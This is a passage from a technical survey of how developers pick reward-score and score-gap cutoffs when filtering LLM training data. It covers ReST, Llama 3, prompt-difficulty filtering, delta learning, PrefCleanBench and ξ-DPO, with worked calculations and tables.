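Normalisation puts scores on one scale, but developers still have to choose a cutoff. They usually fix a value, keep a top percentage of the dataset, keep the best of N responses to each prompt, or train models with several cutoffs and pick the cutoff whose model does best on a validation benchmark (a test reserved for such choices).

A fixed value is the easiest rule to state, but the same value can be strict for one reward model and lax for another. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) shows this with pretraining documents rated by three language models. Keeping documents that scored at least 3 retained the most data under Gemma-3-27B, less under Llama-3.3-70B and the least under Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The three models still ranked the documents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). The paper therefore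 recommends keeping a top percentage, which retains the same amount of data whichever model rates it.

A percentage cutoff works less well when the data change but the reward model stays the same. Yu and colleagues set their cutoffs at the medians of their WildChat data, then reused them, including a minimum ArmoRM score of 0.126, on 20,000 prompts written by Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Together, the cutoffs on the rejected response's score and length had kept 34% of the WildChat prompts, but they kept 81% of the synthetic ones. Training on the filtered synthetic prompts gave a win rate of 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 49.1% without the filter. Keeping only the top 34% again would have discarded about 9,500 more prompts that met the original cutoffs.

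Keeping the best of N responses retains every prompt, even one with only bad responses. Tuning the cutoff on a benchmark avoids guessing, but it requires a training run for each candidate cutoff and favours whatever that benchmark scores highly.

### From rising cutoffs to the top quarter

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential method that uses fixed score values as cutoffs and moves to higher ones during training. In the Grow step, the model generates many responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. In the Improve step, the model trains on the responses that score above a cutoff. The cutoff then rises and the model trains again on the smaller set that remains, at a lower learning rate because models quickly overfit small datasets. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so the method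 uses each batch for several rounds of training.

The first cutoff has to be above the average score of the generated data, so that the model learns only from responses that score better than its usual ones. The researchers tested ReST on machine translation, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, and took their cutoffs from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0.0 meant using the full dataset. When they used fewer steps, they skipped the lower values.

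On one German-to-English dataset, the model generated 100 translations of each sentence, or 16 million examples in total. The original supervised model had an average score of 70.9, now reported on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on all the generated data raised the score to 71.9, and four rounds of filtered training raised it to 77.8. Filtering therefore accounted for 5.9 of the 6.9 points gained. A second Grow step with three more rounds brought the score to 83.1.

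Human raters also preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they rated one Grow step best, while the reward-model score kept rising with more steps. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the trained model's output moved away from the translations it had started with.

They also recognised that a single cutoff could leave harder sentences with no training data. One alternative was to keep a top percentage of the translations of each sentence. Another was to set a separate cutoff for each sentence $x$, between the mean and the maximum of its scores:

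$$\tau_\gamma(x) = \gamma\, V_{\max}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, V_{\text{mean}}(x)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 gives cutoffs of 3.25 for prompt A and −0.25 for prompt B in the earlier example. Their best responses score 4 and 0.5, and only those pass. Raising $\gamma$ makes the rule stricter, but each prompt keeps at least one response as long as $\gamma$ stays below 1 and the prompt's responses don't all score the same.

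In the translation experiments, both alternatives gave similar results to the single cutoff, and with per-sentence percentages the gains levelled off above the 90th percentile. This gives some support for using a single cutoff, but the experiments covered only one task, and scores probably vary more between prompts in a mixture of conversation, code and mathematics.

A rising cutoff is useful only when scores can take more than two values. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a follow-up to ReST, notes that when rewards are 0 or 1, such as from a check on whether a final answer is correct, every cutoff between the two keeps the same responses. *ReST-RL* (2025), a later descendant, uses reward-based filtering to choose prompts and partial solutions as starting points. The model writes a new continuation from each starting point, and reinforcement learning trains it on that continuation, so it does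 not have to copy the rest of a response that happened to score well.

Meta used a top-percentage cutoff in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It treated a training example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum rating. The two signals often disagreed. Because passing either test was enough, the rule always kept at least a quarter of the examples. It could keep a good response that the reward model had underrated, but it also kept bad examples that either signal had overrated.

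In the rest of Llama 3's post-training, the use of scores depended on the task. For prompts in other languages, Meta checked that responses were in the right language and script before using the reward model to select among them. For mathematics and reasoning, it kept solutions with a correct final answer and used reward models to remove those with faulty intermediate steps. It did not use rejection sampling for tool use, such as calling a search engine, because it had seen no gains on its tool benchmarks.

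### What a cutoff does with an imperfect score

The disagreement between ReST's reward model and its human raters is an example of a general effect. A filter that keeps high-scoring responses selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score, so the responses it keeps are worse than their scores suggest.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let $S$ be the score of a response and $Q$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from their means. Assume that they are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and quality rises in a straight line with score on average) with correlation $\rho$. A filter keeps the top share $p$ of responses, which means those with scores above a cutoff $t$. If $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, the averages among the kept responses are

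$$E[S \mid S > t] = \frac{\varphi(t)}{p}, \qquad E[Q \mid S > t] = \rho\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{p}$$

The second formula follows from the first because a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The results below assume a correlation of 0.6, chosen only for illustration.

| Share kept | Cutoff $t$ | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.798 | 0.479 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.271 | 0.763 |
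| 10% | 1.28 | 1.755 | 1.053 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.665 | 1.599 |

At every cutoff, only 60% of the apparent improvement is real. If the filter keeps the top 10% of responses by score, about one in ten of those is below average in quality. The filter also discards about 61% of the responses that are truly in the top 10% for quality. Tightening the cutoff from 10% to 1% raises average quality by 0.55 standard deviations, but discards 90% of the data kept at the 10% cutoff.

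The same reduction applies to best-of-N selection. The highest of 10 normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. If the correlation between score and quality among responses to one prompt is also 0.6, the expected quality of the selected responses is 0.92 and 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. Sampling 100 responses instead of 10 therefore raises expected quality by about 0.6 standard deviations.

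Under this model a stricter cutoff always raises average quality, but with real reward models it may not. The normality assumption doesn't account for errors being larger for some responses than for others. Gulcehre and colleagues found this in translation, where scores varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower on a scale of 0 to 6 than among better ones. They suspect this is because the reward model was trained mostly on good translations. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's score, whatever its quality.

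A few such errors can reverse the benefit of a strict cutoff. Suppose 0.5% of responses are bad, with a quality of −2, but exploit a flaw in the reward model and score higher than all the others. The remaining 99.5% follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.6. Keeping the top 10% then gives an average quality of about 0.91, a little below the 1.05 in the table. Keeping the top 1% gives −0.13, because half of the kept responses are bad. A developer who looked only at the average score would think the stricter filter was better.

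The model also treats the errors of different responses as unrelated, whereas a prompt's arbitrary offset shifts all of its scores together.

### Dropping whole prompts

Yu and colleagues filtered WildChat by setting minimums for the rejected response's score and length, and a maximum for the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They chose these cutoffs by testing one measure at a time. For each measure, they trained models on different subsets of the data, such as the top 75% or the top half, and used ArmoRM to score each model's answers to 470 validation prompts.

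Without a filter, the average validation score was 0.1831. Filtering on the chosen response's score raised it to 0.1841 at best, while filtering on the rejected response's score raised it to 0.1880, when only the top 40% remained. The chosen response was the best of 64 attempts, so it could score well even on a poor prompt. The rejected response was the worst of the 64, so its score better indicates how bad the responses to a prompt can be.

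Length explains a good part of this result. Filtering on the length of the rejected response alone brought the validation score to 0.1859 and achieved more than half of the gain from filtering on that response's score. In a second experiment, on the human-rated HelpSteer2 dataset, the best filter kept 5,081 of 10,161 prompts and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.2% to 34.6%. But that filter's only cutoff was a minimum length for the rejected response, so the experiment provides no evidence for a cutoff on the score.

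The gap cutoff mattered less. On WildChat, the score and length cutoffs alone left 6,762 prompts and gave a win rate of 57.1%, only 0.7 points below the full filter. The paper's table of settings lists the gap cutoff as a minimum, which contradicts its text. The validation results support the text: the half of the prompts with smaller gaps gave 0.1854, and the half with larger gaps gave 0.1799.

The validation score came from ArmoRM, which had also filtered the data and labelled the pairs, so the search for cutoffs was partly circular. However, scores also improved on benchmarks that use other judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the score rose from 37.9 to 43.1. The researchers then used the same cutoff values for a model with 70 billion parameters, and these kept 17,725 of 40,000 prompts. The model scored 82.9 on Arena-Hard when trained on the filtered set and 70.5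 when trained on all 40,000 prompts.

Yu and colleagues tested whether filtering helped by removing bad prompts or only by removing badly matched pairs. They kept all the prompts and chose a less extreme rejected response, at the 25th percentile of the 64 scores. This gave a validation score of 0.1842, against 0.1898 for the full filter. Better pairing therefore recovered only a small part of the gain, which supports their view that some of the prompts were the problem.

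Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied self-play, in which a model trains on pairs of its own responses, labelled by a reward model. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average score of ten responses to it. They ranked about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and compared the quarter with the lowest averages to random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. For each prompt, they made a DPO pair from the best and worst of five responses.

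The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The figures for easier prompts are averages of three random samples.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hard prompts improved all three models, but helped Tulu and Mistral less than the easier prompts did. Llama, the strongest of the three, benefited almost equally from both. Xiao and colleagues conclude that difficulty is relative to the model, so a prompt that one model cannot yet learn much from may be useful to a stronger one. Three models are too few to show where that change occurs, or that capability is the cause.

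A low average score could also reflect an arbitrary offset in the reward model. The researchers report that two reward models with different training data and loss functions gave similar estimates of difficulty, which makes an accidental offset less likely. The difficulty rankings were also fairly stable when a different model wrote the responses. The rankings for Tulu and Llama had a correlation of 0.68, and more than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter were the same for both. Both reward models could still tend to give low scores to the same kinds of prompt.

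The team first tried to make the hard prompts more useful. Training Tulu on all prompts in random order gave a win rate of 34.4%, and ordering them from easy to hard gave 33.8%. Taking the chosen response from 20 attempts instead of 5 did not help either. Taking it from the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct left the win rate at 34.4% when applied to the hardest 20% of prompts and reduced it to 26.1% when applied to the hardest 40%.

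Removing the hardest prompts worked better than removing prompts at random. Tulu's win rate peaked at 36.9% with the hardest 30% removed, compared with 33.5% when 30% were removed at random. For Mistral, removing the hardest 50% raised the win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%, compared with 29.3% for random removal. But the researchers recommend tuning this percentage on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2, and they report these gains on AlpacaEval 2 itself. On Arena-Hard, the improvements over the full set were only 0.6 points for Tulu and 0.5 for Mistral, and Yu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points for similar models there. The evidence that removing hard prompts saves compute without harming the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the model.

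### Weak pairs that still help

Both prompt filters treat low-scoring responses as a bad sign. But Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that DPO can improve a model with pairs in which neither response is better than what the model already writes. They argue that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta") and can keep improving in that direction beyond the better response.

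To show the effect in a simple experiment, the researchers defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 sections on average. SFT on responses with three sections reduced the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which a response with three sections was chosen over one with two raised it to 81.1. DPO with the labels reversed reduced it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three sections in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model trained to prefer three sections over two had learned to write more sections, but the pairs included no upper limit, so it wrote far more than was sensible.

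The effect also appeared with ordinary responses, but it was much smaller. The researchers removed every UltraFeedback response that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. SFT on the chosen responses reduced its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues ran their largest test on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, using the prompts of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. In the original recipe, strong models write the responses, GPT-4o scores them, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt becomes the chosen one. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without a judge. The 3B model was about as capable as the model being trained, averaging 57.5 over eleven benchmarks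 against its 57.2. After DPO on these pairs, the trained model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 with the original data. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 in the original recipe.

A mathematical result in the same paper helps to explain why this can work. It replaces the language model with a much simpler classifier, represented by a vector $\theta_0$, and measures how good a classifier is by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the ideal one, $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, supply the chosen and rejected labels, with cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. If the three vectors have length 1, training moves the student roughly in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and

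$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second. Teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 can therefore point a student with a cosine of 0.8 in a useful direction. The teachers' errors also affect the student, but in a high-dimensional space they are mostly unrelated to the student's errors, so with the right amount of training the improvement outweighs them. The proof covers a linear classifier on idealised data, so it can only suggest what happens in a language model.

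A minimum quality score would discard many of these pairs. In the experiment with bold sections, any minimum above three sections would remove the whole training set. If a developer pooled the original Tülu 3 pairs with the Qwen pairs and kept those with the highest-scoring chosen responses, the filter would tend to remove the Qwen pairs, even though the two sets trained equally good models. A minimum score for the rejected response, as in the WildChat filter, would discard even more, because the method relies on rejected responses from a weaker model.

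Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average difference in GPT-4o's ratings grew, up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, and then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was 11.4 points worse than the model being trained, still raised the benchmark average from 57.2 to 59.3, but this gain was smaller than expected from the difference in ratings. So a floor may be justified in DPO, but it should be somewhat below the level of the model being trained. SFT needs a higher floor, because in these experiments it helped only when the responses came from a stronger model.

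High-quality responses did not guarantee success either. Pairing responses from the 72B Qwen model with those from the 14B or 32B model made the trained model worse. During training, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. The researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid good responses, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own. A cutoff that kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly would select more pairs of this kind.

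These findings conflict less with the two prompt studies than they seem to, because the low scores have different causes. Yu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues had the trained model write all the responses, so scores differed mainly because of the prompts, and a low score could mean that a prompt was unclear or too hard. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed which models wrote the responses, so a low score could simply mean that a smaller model had answered a good prompt. A single floor treats both cases alike because they can't be distinguished by score alone.

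The studies could therefore all be right about their own data. A developer could remove the prompts on which the trained model does worst and still use weak responses to the rest. Testing this would require applying a prompt filter to the Qwen pairs and comparing the result with removing the same number of prompts at random. The findings on the score gap are harder to reconcile. On WildChat, prompts with smaller gaps gave better results, whereas across the 21 Qwen datasets a larger average gap helped until it reached about half a point.

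## How is a cutoff on the gap between two responses chosen?

Developers who filter preference pairs usually apply the cutoff to the gap between the two responses' scores. The main problem with raw scores is that they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

The gap between two responses' scores depends on the reward model's scale. If a second reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as the first, a minimum gap of 1 under the second model keeps pairs whose gap under the first was only 0.5.

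### Four rules for one reward model

Take ten preference pairs with gaps of −2.5, −1.0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.2, 3.0 and 6.0. The simplest rule drops every pair with a negative gap, where the reward model disagrees with the label. A stricter rule requires a minimum gap. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities can be trusted, a developer who wants the reward model to favour the chosen response with probability of at least $p$ should set the minimum to

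$$g_{\min} = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%. A third rule sorts the pairs by gap and drops the lowest $p$%. The fourth keeps a central band, so it also drops the pairs with the largest gaps, on the grounds that they are too easy to teach the model anything or are extreme for some other reason.

| Rule | Pairs discarded | Pairs kept | Pairs kept if every score doubles |
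|---|---|---|---|
| Drop negative gaps | −2.5, −1.0, −0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Require a gap of at least 1 | the six below 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Drop the lowest 20% | −2.5, −1.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Keep the central 80% | −2.5, 6.0 | 8 | 8 |

Only the minimum gap depends on the scale of the scores. The weakness of the two percentage rules is that they remove a fixed share of the data, however many labels are wrong. Dropping the lowest 20% keeps the pair at −0.2, although the reward model scores its rejected response higher. Dropping the lowest 40% would remove that pair, but also the pair at 0.1, whose chosen response scores higher.

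Gaps should come from raw scores. A sigmoid keeps the sign of every gap, but it shrinks the gaps between very high scores so much that some clear preferences would rank near the bottom by gap.

A stricter cutoff gives purer data but less of it, and each equal gain in purity requires discarding more data than the last. In a hypothetical dataset, 20% of labels are wrong, and the gaps follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for correctly labelled pairs and on −1 for wrongly labelled ones.

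| Minimum gap | Share of pairs kept | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 80.0% |
| −1 | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 0 | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 98.9% |

Out of 100 original pairs, a cutoff of −1 removes about 10 wrong labels and 2 correct ones. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 1 removes 3 more wrong labels and 27 more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong label harms training compared with how much a correct one helps. The gaps don't measure this, so developers have to train models to find out.

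### Letting several reward models vote

With more than one reward model, a developer can average the gaps or take a majority vote. Averaging brings back the problem of scale. Suppose three models give a pair gaps of −4, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is −0.77, so the pair is removed. But if the first model's scores have four times the range of the others', its −4 is equivalent to −1, and the mean should have been 0.23. A vote uses only the sign of each gap, so the pair is kept by two votes to one regardless of the models' ranges.

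When several reward models vote on whether to discard a pair, the cutoff is the number of votes required. For example, if six models each order 80% of pairs correctly and make their errors independently, a four-vote cutoff discards 90% of the wrongly labelled pairs and 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Requiring all six votes discards almost no correctly labelled pairs, but only 26% of the wrongly labelled ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong before filtering, 2.5% of the remaining labels are wrong with the four-vote cutoff and 15.6% with the six-vote cutoff.

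Real reward models learn from overlapping data and share some of their errors, so a majority vote among them will do worse than this calculation suggests. The calculation still shows why removing a pair only when every model agrees is a weak filter, because one mistaken model can keep a bad pair in the dataset.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested both voting rules in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data. Eight of the methods look for wrong labels in one of four ways and then either remove the suspect pairs or flip their labels:

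- GPT-4o scores both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected one scores higher.
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself supply an average gap, and the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs are suspect.
- Six public reward models vote, and a pair is suspect if more than half of them prefer the rejected response.
- The same six vote, and a pair is suspect only if all of them do.

The other five methods use no reward model. Two select prompts by the number or variety of their topic tags, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

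The four datasets were HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of harmful prompts with responses labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They range from 8,677 training pairs in HelpSteer2 to 160,800 in HH-RLHF. For each cleaned version, the researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Llama3-8B with the chosen responses, then ran DPO on the pairs. Cleaning therefore affected both stages, and flipping a label meant that SFT trained the model to imitate the response annotators had rejected.

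A reward model that was not used in the cleaning scored the finished models' answers. The table gives the average for the methods that use reward models.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Lowest gaps, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Lowest gaps, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
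| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Removing pairs after a majority vote gave the highest average of all 13 methods on every dataset. Voting had no percentage to tune, while the researchers chose the gap method's reported result from four removal rates, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the gap method. Voting also took less time. For HH-RLHF, the six voting models took less than 6 hours on four H200 processors, while training and running the eight models for the gap method took less than 16 hours. The GPT-4o judge cost about $350.

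Removing suspect pairs generally did better than flipping their labels. Five of the methods for finding these pairs, including GPT-4o and one of the measures based on prompts, were tested with both removal and flipping. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removing a wrongly flagged pair loses one example, but flipping it introduces a wrong label.

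To see what else might explain this, Yeh and Li compared 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged with 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

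Yeh and Li also examined 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed. The two responses were usually similar in quality, and sometimes both suggested something harmful. They argue that GPT-4o, forced to pick one, keeps such a pair about half the time, while the committee's votes are mixed and more likely to remove it. But mixed votes alone would make the committee remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does. A 3–3 split keeps the pair, and if each of the six models chooses at random, the chance that at least four vote against the label is 34%. Even if the models' choices are linked, that chance cannot exceed 50% unless the models lean against the label, as they may well have done on harmful pairs.

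### The result on harmful prompts

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority of the six models voted against raised the average reward from 6.318 to 8.478, while removing only those that all six voted against lowered it to 3.273. This difference is hard to explain, because the unanimous rule removes only the most suspect of the pairs that the majority rule removes.

The same pattern appears more weakly on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, where unanimous removal also did worse than no cleaning and majority removal did better. If the filters worked only by deleting wrong labels, unanimous removal should have done better than no cleaning but worse than majority removal.

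The scoring probably doesn't explain this result. Yeh and Li rescored the answers with two other reward models, and both also ranked majority-vote removal above no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF, and unanimous-vote removal well below no cleaning. But rescoring can't rule out a bad training run, because all three reward models would give that run's answers low scores. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would be more informative.

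Another possible explanation is that small changes in the data switched the model between refusing harmful requests and answering them. Three of the four voting methods gave similarly low rewards on this dataset, between 3.18 and 3.28, as might be expected if the models had settled into one of two behaviours. Measuring each model's refusal rate would test this. The inspected pairs can't be used to test it because they came from the other datasets.

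The gain from majority-vote removal is better supported, because Yeh and Li still found it when they changed other parts of the experiment. With seven alternatives to DPO, the average reward rose in 26 of 28 cases. With DPO and four other base models, it rose in every case on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The method therefore looks dependable on the two datasets that contain many harmful prompts, but much less so on the two that consist mostly of ordinary requests.

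### How much to remove

For the gap method, Yeh and Li also varied the share of pairs removed, and they conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best. This matches earlier estimates of the amount of noise in HH-RLHF. The table shows the average reward at each rate, with the win-tie rate in brackets. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the answer of the model trained on cleaned data at least as highly as that of the model trained on uncleaned data.

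| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.143 (0.570) | 5.931 (0.665) | 6.333 (0.680) | 6.057 (0.660) |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 (0.580) | 3.889 (0.680) | 3.842 (0.615) | 3.731 (0.620) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 (0.650) | 6.482 (0.665) | 5.884 (0.670) | 5.870 (0.705) |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 (0.460) | 6.534 (0.635) | 6.401 (0.600) | 6.544 (0.615) |

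The average rewards give the claim little support. The best removal rate is 30% on HH-RLHF and 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but 40% on HelpSteer2, where it is practically tied with 20% and barely above no cleaning. On UltraFeedback, not filtering works best, and every increase in the share removed lowers the reward. In the same test with one of the methods that use no reward model, removing 10% gives the highest average reward on three of the four datasets.

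UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings instead of human choices, so it need not have the same share of wrong labels as HH-RLHF. A removal rate that matches the share of wrong labels in one dataset may remove mostly correct labels from another.

The figures also vary too erratically to locate an optimum. On HelpSteer2, the reward falls by 0.85 when the first 10% of pairs (about 870) are removed, then recovers completely when the next 10% are removed. There is no obvious reason why the second removal would undo the damage from the first. Chance variation between training runs seems a more likely cause, and variation that large would hide most of the other differences in the table.

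The claim looks better on the win-tie rate, which is highest at 20% or 30% on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback the rate stays between 0.58 and 0.68 while the average reward falls steadily. A reader might take any rate above 0.5 to mean that cleaning helped, but ties count in the cleaned model's favour. If two models are equally good and tie on a share $t$ of the prompts, the win-tie rate is

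$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 0.65 against the other. Ties are likely when GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, and the benchmark doesn't report them separately. Even 0.68, the highest rate for UltraFeedback in the table, would be consistent with no improvement if 36% of comparisons were ties. With only 200 prompts, chance adds an uncertainty of nearly 7 percentage points either way.

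Other results from the benchmark also show that the win-tie rate can be misleading. On UltraFeedback, all 13 cleaning methods had win-tie rates above 0.5, but only three had a higher average reward than no cleaning. One of the additional reward models scored the model trained on uncleaned data above all 13 trained on cleaned data. On HelpSteer2 with CPO, a different training algorithm, majority-vote removal reduced the average reward from 6.920 to 4.305, but its win-tie rate was still 0.705.

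The two measures can legitimately differ. A model that wins narrowly on most prompts and loses badly on a few will have a high win-tie rate and a low average, but a developer would still want to know about those losses. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would make the comparison much clearer.

### Choosing the gap when building pairs

If the model being trained writes the responses itself, a developer can sample many of them and choose which two to pair, instead of discarding pairs with an unsuitable gap. Developers usually pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which gives the largest possible gap. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that as they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, this method gave worse results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while results for three other models fluctuated or eventually declined.

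To find better pairs, they sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they then picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those with scores closest to $\mu_x - 2s_x$, $\mu_x - s_x$, $\mu_x$, $\mu_x + s_x$ and $\mu_x + 2s_x$, where $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's scores. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, one for each pairing, and trained four models on each, for a total of 84 runs.

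Training worked best when the chosen response was either the highest-scoring one or the one at $\mu_x + 2s_x$, and the rejected response was the one at $\mu_x - 2s_x$ rather than the lowest-scoring one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing $\mu_x + 2s_x$ with $\mu_x - 2s_x$ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing $\mu_x + 2s_x$ with $\mu_x + s_x$ gave only 34.63%, though no pairing made any model worse than it was before DPO.

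Pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best models. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model overfits, perhaps by learning to avoid a few very bad responses that it would rarely write anyway. For pairs of two high-scoring responses, the loss hardly fell, presumably because the model could not tell them apart.

This helps explain the conflicting findings on gaps in the previous section. In the WildChat experiment, the gaps differed because the prompts did, and a large gap could be a sign of an unclear prompt. Here every dataset contained the same prompts, and only the choice of responses changed. Larger gaps helped until the rejected response became extreme, which resembles what Geng and colleagues found when they varied the models that wrote the responses.

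Like per-prompt z-scores, these positions do not depend on a reward model's offset or scale, so the rule selects the same pairs from two reward models whose scores differ only in those respects. But it also selects a pair from every prompt, even when the responses' scores barely differ. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, responses at $\mu_x \pm 2s_x$ are only 0.08 apart, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-scoring response a 52% chance of being preferred. A minimum raw gap would exclude such pairs.

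Few developers will want to sample 200 responses to every prompt to locate $\mu_x - 2s_x$, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random responses as the rejected response and the best of all available responses as the chosen one. Results improved with more samples, up to a point. The researchers also tested this rule with a Skywork reward model.

They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu_x - 2s_x$, but if scores are normally distributed, the approximation is rather loose. The lowest of five scores averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below $\mu_x - 2s_x$ just 11% of the time. The lowest of 200 averages about 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. The shortcut may therefore work mainly because it avoids the very worst responses. If so, the exact position of the rejected response matters less than the 21-way comparison suggests.

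### Why a cutoff does not carry over to another dataset

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, show how much the same rule can mean on different data. Their method needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. It computes a gap from the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the chosen response, $\ell_c$, and to the rejected one, $\ell_r$:

$$m = \frac{\ell_c - \ell_r}{|\ell_c + \ell_r|}$$

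If $\ell_c$ is −0.8 and $\ell_r$ is −1.2, then $m$ is 0.4 divided by 2.0, or 0.2. The value always lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the model assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response.

Training pushes each pair's gap up towards a target, $\xi$, and pairs already above it have almost no influence. The target therefore also serves as an upper cutoff. Removing those pairs' remaining influence changed the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 57.5% to 57.2%.

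The team set $\xi$ at a percentile of the gaps before training. It chose the 99.9th percentile for two of its datasets, one made for Mistral-7B and one for Llama-3-8B. Both datasets use UltraFeedback prompts, but the Llama gaps are more spread out, so $\xi$ was 0.45 for the Mistral data and 0.90 for the Llama data. Using 0.45 on the Llama data would cut off between 1% and 5% of pairs instead of 0.1%. Using 0.90 on the Mistral data would cut off almost none, because the largest gap there is 0.91.

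Percentiles solve this problem, but the right percentile also varied. On the Mistral data, lowering it from 99.9 to 95 reduced the win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%. On a second Llama dataset, raising it from 95 to 99.9 reduced the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. The model had scored 24.0% before any preference training. Much of that collapse probably came from the target rather than the filter, because a higher $\xi$ readmits a few pairs but also pushes all the others towards a much larger separation.

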